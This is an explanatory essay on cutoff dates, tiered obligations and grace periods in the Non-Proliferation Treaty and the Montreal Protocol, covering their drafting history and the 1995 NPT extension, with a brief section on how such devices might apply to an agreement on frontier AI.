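# Cutoff dates and phased obligations in treaties, and whether an AI agreement could use them

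## Cutoff dates, tiers and grace periods in treaties

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty sets no end date for this distinction. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires every member eventually to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, but it gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years to meet the early deadlines.

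The NPT and the Montreal Protocol each contain a cutoff date, the day that decides which group a state, product or contract belongs to. Each group is a tier with its own rights and duties under the treaty. The NPT uses grandfathering, which lets those who already had something on the cutoff date keep it and bars others from acquiring it. The Montreal Protocol relies mainly on a grace period, a fixed delay before a duty binds some of the parties. A developing country that may use this delay is called an Article 5 party, after the article that grants the delay.

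The Montreal Protocol also includes some grandfathering. It limits each country to a percentage of its own baseline, a measured past or future level used to calculate the limit. For CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans), the baseline for developed countries was their consumption in 1986. After later meetings tightened the schedule, these countries were allowed 25 per cent of their baseline from 1994 and none from 1996. Heavy users therefore kept their advantage until 1996. In 1994, a country that had used 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could still use 25,000, while one that had used 1,000 tonnes could use 250.

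### Consent, and the states that stay outside

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party (a "third State") without that state's consent. According to the scholarly commentary *Article 34*, this rule rests on the sovereignty and independence of states, but it is not absolute.

The exceptions are narrow, though. A non-party takes on a duty if the parties intend it to and it expressly accepts in writing (Article 35). Rights are easier to confer, because the parties may presume that a non-party assents to a benefit (Article 36). A treaty rule can also bind states that never signed if it becomes custom, a general practice that states treat as law (Article 38). None of this helps negotiators who want to quickly stop a capability from spreading. Article 35 still requires consent, which the states disadvantaged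 by a cutoff have the most reason to withhold, and custom depends on how states at large behave.

A treaty can regulate only its members' conduct, so whoever drafts a membership clause must also decide how members will treat non-parties. Article III of the NPT, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. Safeguards are inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The rule covers sales to non-parties, including those that have since tested a bomb, because the treaty counts only states that tested one before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The safeguards condition applies only to the material involved in the sale, not to the buyer's other nuclear activities.

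The Montreal Protocol is harsher on non-parties. Under the current text of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), each party had to ban imports of the first-listed chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990 and exports to them from 1 January 1993. Parties must also withhold new subsidies, credits and guarantees for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. The original 1987 text, also published by UNEP, already included an import ban. The parties may allow trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls and it has submitted data to prove it, so the penalty depends more on a state's conduct than on whether it has joined. A state that has not accepted the controls on a given substance counts as a non-party for that substance, even if it is a party for others.

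Accession means joining a treaty after its original signing period. The Vienna Convention allows it only where the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree, so a closed treaty is legally possible. Any state may accede to the NPT at any time, but the date of accession doesn't affect its tier. France and China joined only in 1992, but as nuclear-weapon states, because both had tested before 1967. Under Article 17 of the Montreal Protocol, a latecomer must immediately meet all the obligations that already apply to the founding members, unless it qualifies as an Article 5 party. A developed country that joined in 1996 would therefore have faced a CFC limit of zero on arrival and gained no time by waiting.

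### The five choices

Anyone drafting such a clause has to choose what to sort, which test to use, which date the test refers to, how long the sorting lasts, and how a member moves from one group to another. The two treaties differ on nearly all of these choices.

| Choice | NPT | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause sorts | States | States, with side rules for some factories and equipment |
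| Test | Has the state made and exploded a nuclear device? | Is it a developing country that uses less than 0.3 kg of the first-listed chemicals per person a year? |
| Date | Before 1 January 1967 | The day the protocol takes effect for that state, or any later day until 1 January 1999 |
| Duration | No end date, since a decision of 1995 | Ten years' delay for the early controls, separate schedules for later chemicals |
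| Changing group | No route short of amending the treaty | Reclassification on new data or by decision of the parties |

Treaties usually set different rules for different states, because states sign them, but they can also do so for particular factories or machines. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developed country could add a plant's output to its 1986 production if the plant was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day the protocol opened for signature. The country's legislation had to provide for the plant before 1 January 1987, the builders had to finish by the end of 1990, and national consumption could not rise above 0.5 kg per person. The protocol also requires Article 5 parties to stop using HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs, in 2030, but they may use a small quantity for another decade, partly to service refrigerators and air conditioners that already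 exist on 1 January 2030. Rules like these protect money that people have already spent, and they weaken a treaty less than exempting a whole country would.

The NPT's test is simple because a nuclear explosion is a single event that is hard to hide, and nobody has to measure anything afterwards. The Montreal Protocol's test requires judging both whether a country is developing and how much it consumes. The protocol's text doesn't define "developing country", so the parties had to settle the matter at their meetings, and UNEP's list of their decisions has two entries titled "Definition of developing countries". The consumption figure depends on numbers that each government reports about itself. Some governments lacked complete data, and in UNEP's *Decision VI/5* the parties let the protocol's secretariat classify such countries for two years, with a possible extension if they had asked for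 help.

The NPT uses a single 1967 cutoff date for all countries, which had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. This is consistent with the Vienna Convention's rule (Article 28) that a treaty does not normally bind a party in relation to acts before it took effect, because the cutoff makes no earlier act unlawful. It uses earlier acts to sort the parties, and the duties that follow concern only what they do after joining. UNEP's *Article 5* instead sets a date that differs from country to country, with 1 January 1999 as the last day on which a country could qualify. A future date gives governments time to change their position in either direction before it arrives.

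The NPT's inequality became indefinite only in 1995. Article X called for a conference twenty-five years after entry into force, at which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* adds that the parties wanted to decide by consensus if they could. On 11 May 1995 they decided that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" (The World and Japan database, 1995). The states without nuclear weapons thus gave up the leverage of a possible expiry, but they kept the conferences that review how the treaty is working, which are held every five years if a majority asks for one.

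Graduation is a move from the tier with lighter duties to the tier with full duties. Whether a treaty needs a rule for it depends largely on the test that sorts states into tiers. The NPT's test is a past event, which no state can now bring about, so no state can be reclassified unless the date is moved. Moving it would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the safeguards. Each nuclear-weapon state can therefore veto the admission of a sixth. The Montreal Protocol's test uses consumption per head, which changes every year. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/15*, an Article 5 party that exceeds its ceiling does not automatically lose that status. The parties chose to consider such cases individually, at the country's request, and the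 possible remedies include reduction schedules and financial help.

Tiers can also affect voting. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. The Montreal Protocol departs from this rule for cuts in chemicals it already controls. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote binds all parties, as long as it includes a majority of the Article 5 parties (developing countries) present and voting and a majority of the others. Developing countries got both more time and the power, as a group, to block a faster timetable.

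### Why negotiators accept unequal terms

These treaties are unequal mostly because they bind only states that consent. A state that already has a valuable capability can keep it by staying outside, so an agreement that starts by taking the capability away will probably start without that state. The rules on entry into force show which states the drafters thought they needed. The NPT could not take effect until the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States, all nuclear powers, had ratified it along with forty other signatories. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, since a treaty among light users would have done little for the ozone layer.

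Holders sometimes agree to give up what they have. Developed countries accepted a CFC limit of zero before anyone else did. They had substitutes, and Article 10A of the Montreal Protocol commits the parties to passing the best of them on to developing countries on favourable terms. The nuclear powers had no comparable replacement for their weapons in 1968, and their duty under the NPT is to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, without a deadline. How unequal an agreement needs to be therefore depends a good deal on what the holders would have left if they disarmed or stopped.

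The other reason is that waiting makes things worse. In the UN debate recorded in *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959), delegates heard an American press estimate that at least twelve countries, beyond the three that then had nuclear weapons, could begin producing them in about five years. By a crude count, that would raise the number of pairs of states that must be satisfied with each other's compliance from three to 105, and any of the fifteen states could refuse to sign. Four days after that debate, members voted 68 to none, with 12 abstentions, for the UN General Assembly resolution *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959). By 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised US President Lyndon Johnson, thought the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" in controlling the spread.

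This argument comes most naturally to those who already have the weapons. Johnson's advisers also worried that American "diplomatic and military influence would wane" as more countries armed, which gives other countries no reason to accept a freeze. Critics have raised this objection since the freeze was first proposed. In the 1959 debate, a critic of the Irish draft that led to that year's resolution complained that it merely sought to prevent an increase in the number of states with nuclear weapons and did not mention prohibiting them. Such unequal treatment weakens a treaty's legitimacy, the belief among those bound by a rule that it deserves to be followed, apart from fear or payment. The Montreal Protocol gave easier terms to the countries that had used the least ozone-depleting substances, and a multilateral fund financed by developed countries pays their agreed extra costs of complying.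 It therefore gave much less cause for the kind of resentment the NPT has caused.

### Frontier AI, training compute and open-weight models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the class without changing when a developer releases a better one. The nearest equivalent to the protocol's kilograms per head is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Drafters could write a training compute threshold into an agreement, though compute measures capability only indirectly. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A cutoff date can stop a developer from publishing new open-weight models, but copies of those already published would remain available.

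## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed the nuclear-weapon states at five

The NPT separates nuclear-weapon states from other parties with a single sentence in Article IX, which also covers signature and entry into force. Article IX(3), as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The definition names no states, but five met it: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France (which first tested in 1960) and China (which first tested in October 1964).

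### Made, exploded, and before the date

Because the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state requires a state to have "manufactured" a weapon, hosting American weapons brought West Germany no closer to that status. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe that West German forces were to use if war broke out. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, reports that the Americans had custody of the weapons and the Germans had the delivery systems and training.

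The word "exploded" in the treaty's definition excludes a state with an untested arsenal. South Africa built a few devices in the 1970s and 1980s, never detonated one, and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The cutoff date would have excluded it anyway, so Israel shows the effect of the explosion requirement more clearly. Israel secretly became able to build a device around 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Had it finished a bomb in 1966 but not tested it that year, it would still not have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, and a test in 1967 would have come too late. A state can therefore hold dozens of warheads and still count as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

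India meets every part of the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state except the date. It made and exploded a device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful, but the definition covers any "other nuclear explosive device".

Any cutoff between China's first test in 1964 and India's in 1974 would have produced the same five states. A cutoff in 1963 would have left out China, and one in 1959 would have left out France as well. But nobody knew in 1967 that a sixth country would not test until 1974.

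### Where the sentence came from

Earlier texts classified states by whether they had nuclear weapons, regardless of when they got them. Ireland's 1961 UN resolution, the starting point for the later negotiations, called on "States at present possessing nuclear weapons" to seek an agreement under which they would not pass them on. The wording appears in *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified internal history from the U.S. Department of State. Read strictly, "at present" meant four countries, because China had not yet tested a weapon. Similar language was still in use in July 1966, when Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Soviet delegate in Geneva a trial text that placed duties on governments "possessing nuclear weapons".

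The two superpowers had each submitted a full draft in 1965, the Americans on 17 August and the Soviets on 24 September. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet diplomat who had worked on non-proliferation since the 1950s, compares them in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. Both drafts would have made the treaty permanent. Only the American draft provided for a conference to review how the treaty was working, and only the Soviet draft had an amendment procedure. The main disagreement was over what the nuclear powers could share with their allies. Washington wanted to leave room for a multilateral nuclear force within NATO, and Moscow wanted a treaty that would block it, mostly because of West Germany.

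Once the United States had given up on the multilateral force, it could draft the treaty with the Soviet Union. The two governments jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, and settled most of the text between themselves before showing it to the other members. On 24 August 1967 they tabled identical drafts containing the final definition of a nuclear-weapon state, with a cutoff date that was already nearly eight months in the past.

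Timerbaev says that the co-chairs added the definition because, without it, a state that made nuclear weapons even after the treaty took effect could have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. The fixed date rules out two ways this could have happened. A state outside the treaty could have armed first and then joined as a nuclear-weapon state, since any state may accede at any time. A member could have broken its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and then argued that the promise no longer applied because it now possessed them. A definition based on current possession would have given that argument some support.

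The American government gave other states a similar reason. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which embassies delivered with the draft, says the definition serves the treaty's primary purpose, which is to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. It justifies the date by citing UN General Assembly Resolution 2149, which urged all states to avoid any action that might encourage proliferation or hamper agreement on a treaty. The Nuclear Information Project's chronology dates that resolution to November 1966, so the cutoff fell on the following 1 January.

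This is a rather weak legal argument. The resolution was an appeal and set no date, and a country that ignored it and tested in December 1966 would have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. But the argument gave the co-chairs an answer to anyone who complained that they were changing the rules after the fact. Nobody had much reason to complain, since no new country had tested between 1 January and 24 August 1967.

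### No prize for a quick test

If the co-chairs had instead used the day the treaty took effect, which turned out to be 5 March 1970, any government that exploded a device within about thirty months of seeing the draft would have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. This was a real possibility. American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire nuclear weapons, and officials at Australia's Atomic Energy Commission believed that they could build one "on short notice", as the National Security Archive records. Because the cutoff date had already passed, a hurried test brought no legal gain and would only have made the country harder to bring into the treaty.

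This removes only the reward the treaty itself could have offered. A government that wants a deterrent and doesn't care about its legal status can stay outside the treaty and build one, as India and Pakistan did. Kumar, writing on India's rejection of the treaty, asks why the country did not test before 1967 and whether its leaders misjudged what the treaty would mean for them. Part of the answer may be that they could not have known before August 1967 that the cutoff would be the end of 1966.

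Timerbaev notes that the definition reached the final text unchanged, although other governments got the co-chairs to rewrite much of the text around it, including the clauses on disarmament, duration and amendment. Its odd position in the treaty also dates from the August draft. That draft would have taken effect only after "all nuclear-weapon States signatory to this Treaty" had ratified it, so the drafters needed to define the term there. They later replaced this condition with ratification by the three depositary governments, which keep the treaty's documents, and forty others, but they left the definition where it was. The change also meant that France or China could no longer hold up the whole treaty by signing it and then not ratifying.

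### France and China, included in their absence

Neither France nor China took part in the talks. France had a seat on the Geneva committee but never used it, because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise. China belonged to neither the committee nor the United Nations, and by 1963 it had made clear that it would not sign a non-proliferation agreement. In September of that year the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his American and British counterparts that an agreement would be worthwhile even without the two countries. According to the U.S. Department of State history, the American arms control agency reached the same view about China in May 1964, because it thought insisting on China's participation would make any agreement impossible.

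The drafters therefore needed a rule that would work whether or not France and China ever agreed to it, and they based it on past nuclear explosions. This made both countries nuclear-weapon states from the day the treaty opened for signature, so they could join without disarming first. An earlier cutoff, or a list naming only the other three, would have required both to give up their weapons before joining, which neither was likely to do. When they acceded in 1992, nobody had to negotiate their status.

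A country's status as a nuclear-weapon state thus does not depend on joining the treaty, and this had practical effects long before 1992. Article III requires safeguards only on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. A member could therefore sell reactor fuel to France, which had made no commitments under the treaty, without asking for inspections, while the same sale to India or Israel required them. As early as September 1967, during the negotiations, the Soviet delegation understood that inspectors would not go to a joint Franco-German facility at Grenoble, and the Belgian observer preferred a reading that left facilities in France outside the safeguards system because France was a nuclear-weapon state, according to a later volume of the U.S. Department of State history.

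France tried to make the arrangement look less one-sided by telling the UN General Assembly in June 1968 that it would not sign but would behave as if it had. China gave no similar assurance during the negotiations, and it was China's position that troubled India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. Kumar suggests that India may have felt unable to sign a treaty that recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state even though China had not taken part in the talks.

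### What the status carries

The first three articles give the tiers different duties. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". Firmage (1969), in *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, points out that this wording is broad enough to forbid giving a device to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is not a state. A nuclear-weapon state also may not help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such devices, but it may help another nuclear-weapon state to design and build warheads, provided it does not hand over finished ones. Article I does not limit the size of a nuclear-weapon state's own arsenal, and the only duty concerning that arsenal is the promise in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament.

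The American government interpreted even these duties narrowly. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate in 1968 that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted", in testimony that Firmage reproduces. By Rusk's account, the ban covered bombs and warheads but not the missiles or aircraft that carry them, the stationing of American weapons on allied territory, or joint planning for their use. West Germany in particular had pressed Washington for assurances on these points.

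Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear devices, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Taken literally, Articles I and II do not stop such a state from advising a country outside the treaty on how to build a bomb, because Article I bars only the nuclear-weapon states from giving help, and Article II bars the others only from getting it. The export rule in Article III binds all parties but does not cover advice.

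The obligations of nuclear-weapon states and other members differ most visibly on inspections. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Founding members in this group had to start negotiating the arrangements within 180 days of the treaty taking effect and have them in force within eighteen months of starting. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, even on their civilian power stations.

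The safeguards requirement bothered America's allies because most of them had nuclear industries, though they did not want nuclear weapons. At a NATO council meeting in September 1967, the West German ambassador called the latest Soviet text discriminatory, and his Italian colleague agreed. The Canadian representative said that his government would reconsider its objection if the United States and the United Kingdom publicly promised to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. Both countries made that offer, and the American version excluded only activities with direct national security significance. Firmage notes that the Soviet Union made no such offer. The offers eased the complaint about commercial disadvantage, but they were voluntary, and the treaty still requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards.

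### The amendment lock

Article VIII sets other obstacles to changing the definition besides the veto it gives each nuclear-weapon state. Any party may propose an amendment, but a conference is required only if one-third of the parties request it, which is 64 states on the 2022 count of 191. At least 96 parties, including every veto-holder, must then approve the text. The amendment takes effect only after a majority that also includes every veto-holder has ratified it, so a veto-holder that voted in favour can still block it by not ratifying.

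The definition also affects who can veto a change to it, because every nuclear-weapon state that is a party to the treaty has a veto over amendments. Three states held this veto until 1992, when France and China joined the treaty and brought the number to five. Non-nuclear-weapon states that are parties also have a veto if they sit on the IAEA's governing board when the amendment is circulated. A country seeking to become the sixth nuclear-weapon state would therefore need the consent of the existing five and of any regional rival that had a veto through its board seat.

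The co-chairs first proposed that an amendment should bind every party once enough states had ratified it. Romania objected in October 1967, other delegations supported Romania, and the draft of January 1968 made amendments binding only on the states that ratify them. This protects a minority from new duties it has not accepted. It also means that if an amendment recognized a sixth nuclear-weapon state, parties that had ratified it could sell that state uranium without safeguards, while the others would still have to require safeguards.

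Timerbaev writes that the treaty was made hard to amend on purpose. The two co-chairs, he says, regarded the amendment procedure as essential to the treaty's strength, while the non-nuclear governments saw amendments and review conferences as a way to weaken the nuclear powers and perhaps end the discrimination between the two groups. Moscow feared that a review conference might reopen the provisions setting out each group's obligations, so in December 1966 it suggested wording that barred a review from weakening them. The Americans countered with a milder formula about checking whether the treaty's goals were being met, and the final text is close to that. A review conference can criticise the nuclear-weapon states, but it cannot change the cutoff date.

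The five would keep their status even if they disarmed, because it depends on their having built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. If the United Kingdom scrapped its last warhead, it would still be exempt from compulsory inspections and keep its veto over amendments to the treaty, and Article II would not forbid it to build another.

### One Soviet seat, fifteen successor states

The treaty has no rule for what happens to nuclear-weapon status if the state that exploded a device ceases to exist. Before ratification, this question arose mainly over Western Europe, where some governments hoped for a political union that might inherit the British or French arsenal. Rusk told the Senate that the treaty would not prevent a new federated European state from succeeding to the nuclear status of one of its members, if the federation controlled all its own external security. On the American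 view, a state could therefore inherit the status without having tested a device itself.

The Soviet leadership had faced a version of the problem in 1968. Ukraine and Belarus were Soviet republics with their own seats at the United Nations, which made them eligible to sign the treaty, and they asked Moscow whether they should. According to Timerbaev, Moscow answered that joining as nuclear powers would increase the number of nuclear powers, which the treaty was meant to prevent, while joining as non-nuclear states would put all nuclear activity on their territory under international inspection. Neither republic signed.

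When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its strategic weapons were on the territory of four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Article IX(3) did not settle which of them, if any, was the state that had "manufactured and exploded" a device before 1967. Kazakhstan could point out that the Soviet Union had first tested a device there, in 1949. Rusk's criterion did not help either, because all four now controlled their own defence and foreign policy. If all four had inherited the status, the treaty would have had eight nuclear-weapon states without an amendment.

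The governments concerned settled this in the Lisbon Protocol, which Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the United States signed on 23 May 1992. It made all four former Soviet republics successors to the Soviet Union under START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty to cut strategic arsenals. But Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan undertook to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, which left Russia as the only successor to the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear-weapon state. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists Russia as a nuclear-weapon state and a depositary, with the Soviet dates of signature and ratification. The other fourteen former republics have their own accession dates, from Lithuania in September 1991 to Ukraine in December 1994.

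Belarus acceded in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine held out until 5 December 1994, when it acceded and received security assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom in the Budapest Memorandum, signed the same day. The last warheads did not leave the three countries until 1996, so for a time some non-nuclear-weapon members still had Soviet weapons on their soil. Article II forbids such members to receive, make or acquire nuclear devices but does not mention weapons already on their soil, which may have made the transition easier to accommodate. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and, on a much larger scale, in 2022.

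## What the other states received for accepting fewer rights

Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994 in exchange for security assurances it had negotiated for itself. Most non-nuclear-weapon states joined on common terms that their diplomats had won from the two superpowers. The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, had no article on disarmament or peaceful nuclear explosions and almost nothing on civil nuclear power. The June 1968 text covered all three. Members also benefited when a neighbour joined, because that neighbour gave up nuclear weapons too.

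### Civil nuclear help and cheap explosions

The superpowers' joint draft of August 1967 mainly protected each party's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. According to Timerbaev, other governments tried to turn this into a duty to help. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, wanted the advanced countries to be legally required to provide technical assistance, as compensation for the research that other states would give up. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers regularly hand over a set amount of fissile material, which can fuel reactors or bombs. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called what these countries wanted in return for signing a "ransom".

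In the final text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Article IV commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Parties able to do so must also help others develop those uses further. The article sets no amounts, prices or deadlines, and no body can rule that a supplier has done too little. A state that cannot buy a reactor can do little more than complain at a review conference. The right to a civil nuclear programme is firmer, because it only requires other parties not to treat the treaty as a ban on one.

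Article IV was vague, but Lawrence Weiler, one of the American negotiators, told Kimball and Atlas (2017), in *Lawrence Weiler*, that he doubted there would have been a treaty without it. He recalled that countries without nuclear weapons did not want the talks to divide the world into haves and have-nots in anything beyond weapons.

Article V is more exact. In the 1960s some American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and reservoirs with nuclear explosions. India and Brazil argued that non-nuclear states should have the right to build such devices themselves. That would have defeated the treaty's purpose, because the same device could destroy a city. The superpowers instead offered a service that would give non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, at a charge "as low as possible" that excluded research and development costs. The parties also promised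 to start negotiating the arrangements soon after the treaty took effect.

The IAEA adopted guidelines for observing peaceful nuclear explosions in 1972 and set up a unit to study them in 1974. Timerbaev reports that no government ever officially asked for one, because of the danger of contamination and the lack of any convincing use. The other states therefore gained nothing from the benefit whose price the treaty had specified most carefully. The United States gave up its own programme in 1973, by his account, and the Soviet Union ended its programme in 1988 after 124 explosions.

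### Disarmament talks

Mexico proposed the first draft of what became Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in September 1967. It listed what the nuclear powers should negotiate, including the destruction of all existing stockpiles. In January 1968 the superpowers kept Mexico's phrase about negotiating in good faith but dropped the list. Sweden then got them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date". Romania wanted concrete reductions within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March. In May the Soviets suggested wording about eliminating stockpiles, but withdrew it when the Americans objected.

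The remaining duty is "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures", and it falls on every party, including those without nuclear weapons. Weiler admitted that the phrasing left "a little squidgy room". A nuclear power can negotiate for decades, agree to nothing and still claim to have complied. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in a 1996 advisory opinion, in which its judges unanimously found an obligation to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Advisory opinions do not bind states.

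The promise had some effect. The superpowers announced talks on limiting strategic weapons on the day the treaty opened for signature, which Weiler says was no coincidence, and the talks led to agreements in 1972. But the stockpiles kept growing for years. Malaysia's delegate told the 1995 conference that the two largest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, and that the other three had gone from 400 to almost 1,200 (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995). The two largest arsenals had peaked at a much higher level between those years and were already shrinking by 1995.

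### Reviews, withdrawal and promises outside the text

Article VIII lets a majority of the parties call a review conference every five years. Sweden proposed this as a compromise after Moscow came to oppose automatic conferences, which it thought would destabilise the treaty. Britain, with Italian support, widened the reviews to cover the preamble, which goes into more detail on disarmament than Article VI does. But a conference cannot order a government to do anything. The 1980 and 1990 conferences ended without an agreed declaration, according to both Timerbaev and Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, and so did several later ones.

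The right to withdraw is the only benefit that a non-nuclear state can enforce alone. Under Article X, a party may leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events, but it needs nobody's approval. Brazil and Romania objected to involving the Council, without success. The notice makes withdrawal risky, because it warns the state's rivals that it may be about to build a bomb and gives them three months to react.

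The NPT contains no security assurances, either positive (promises to help a state attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons) or negative (promises not to use nuclear weapons against a state). The nuclear powers gave positive assurances separately in 1968. Weiler regretted that the negotiators had not got further on both kinds, but said that every proposed formula would have hurt either the Soviet or the American position. On 11 April 1995, six days before the extension conference opened, the Security Council adopted Resolution 984, which acknowledged pledges by all five nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. The Arms Control Association describes these pledges as unilateral, so a government that withdrew its pledge would not be breaking the NPT.

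### What allies got

Alliances gave some non-nuclear states much stronger protection than this. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces what West Germany received. Washington had promoted the multilateral NATO force partly to give West Germany a voice in nuclear matters without a bomb of its own, but dropped the force to get the treaty. In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told President Johnson that nobody expected shared weapons any longer, so long as Germans knew "which voice they would have in nuclear strategy".

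That December NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany had a permanent seat. In January 1967 the chief American negotiator, William Foster, went to Bonn and answered detailed questions about what the treaty would still allow NATO to do. The West Germans said they were satisfied, but they kept disputing the treaty's terms on inspections and duration.

The prospect of losing alliance protection also served as a threat. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, later wrote that if an ally built nuclear weapons and claimed an independent right to fire them, the United States would have to "dilute or withdraw" its commitment to that ally. An ally that renounced nuclear weapons therefore kept protection it might otherwise have lost, whereas India, which belonged to no alliance, had no such protection to lose. Japan also had a security treaty with the United States, but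 in the NPT talks it wanted the nuclear powers to commit clearly to disarming. It also worried that inspections would interfere with its nuclear power industry, so Washington sent a team of about six to reassure it.

### Twenty-five years instead of for ever

Both superpowers wanted a permanent treaty. Italy was the first to resist, in August 1965, when Fanfani suggested that non-nuclear states give up nuclear weapons only for a set period, during which the nuclear powers would have to make progress on disarmament. Non-aligned governments disliked the idea because it still placed duties only on the states without weapons. In October 1967 Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that had not given six months' notice of leaving. That month Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, wrote to the American secretary of state to propose five-year periods. In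 November a Swiss memorandum argued that nuclear technology was changing too unpredictably for a permanent treaty.

In January 1968 the superpowers agreed to a 25-year term, to be followed by a majority vote on extending the treaty. Weiler called this "the final concession we made in order to get a treaty".

The concession mattered because no nuclear-weapon state could veto the extension decision, though each can veto an amendment. By 1995 the treaty had 178 parties, so a majority was 90 votes, and the nuclear-weapon states had five. Article X let the conference decide only how long to extend the treaty, so it could not end the treaty immediately. But it could choose one short period, after which the treaty would lapse, or a series of periods with a vote before each. The vote on duration let many dissatisfied states apply pressure together while staying in the treaty, whereas a state that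 withdraws acts alone and looks dangerous.

The text went to the UN General Assembly in April 1968. The United States had hesitated to hold the debate, fearing that the treaty would not win a majority, and its diplomats lobbied doubtful governments. On 12 June the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and the 21 countries that abstained included India, Brazil, Argentina, France, Spain and Algeria. More than sixty countries signed on 1 July, but West Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland did not. Support among the countries most able to build a bomb was therefore weaker than the vote suggested.

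### The extension of 1995

The conference that would decide the treaty's future opened in New York on 17 April 1995 and considered three proposals. Canada's proposal for indefinite extension eventually had 111 sponsors. Indonesia and 13 other states proposed extending the treaty for 25-year periods that would keep renewing. Mexico proposed indefinite extension together with recommendations on disarmament.

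Canada's list suggests an easy majority, but du Preez (2026), who was a South African delegate, doubts it in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. He recalls that many delegations signed without instructions from their capitals and would probably have voted for something else. Two advocacy groups that surveyed the delegations' statements counted 63 to 73 in favour of unconditional indefinite extension, and about 92 undecided or in favour of alternatives.

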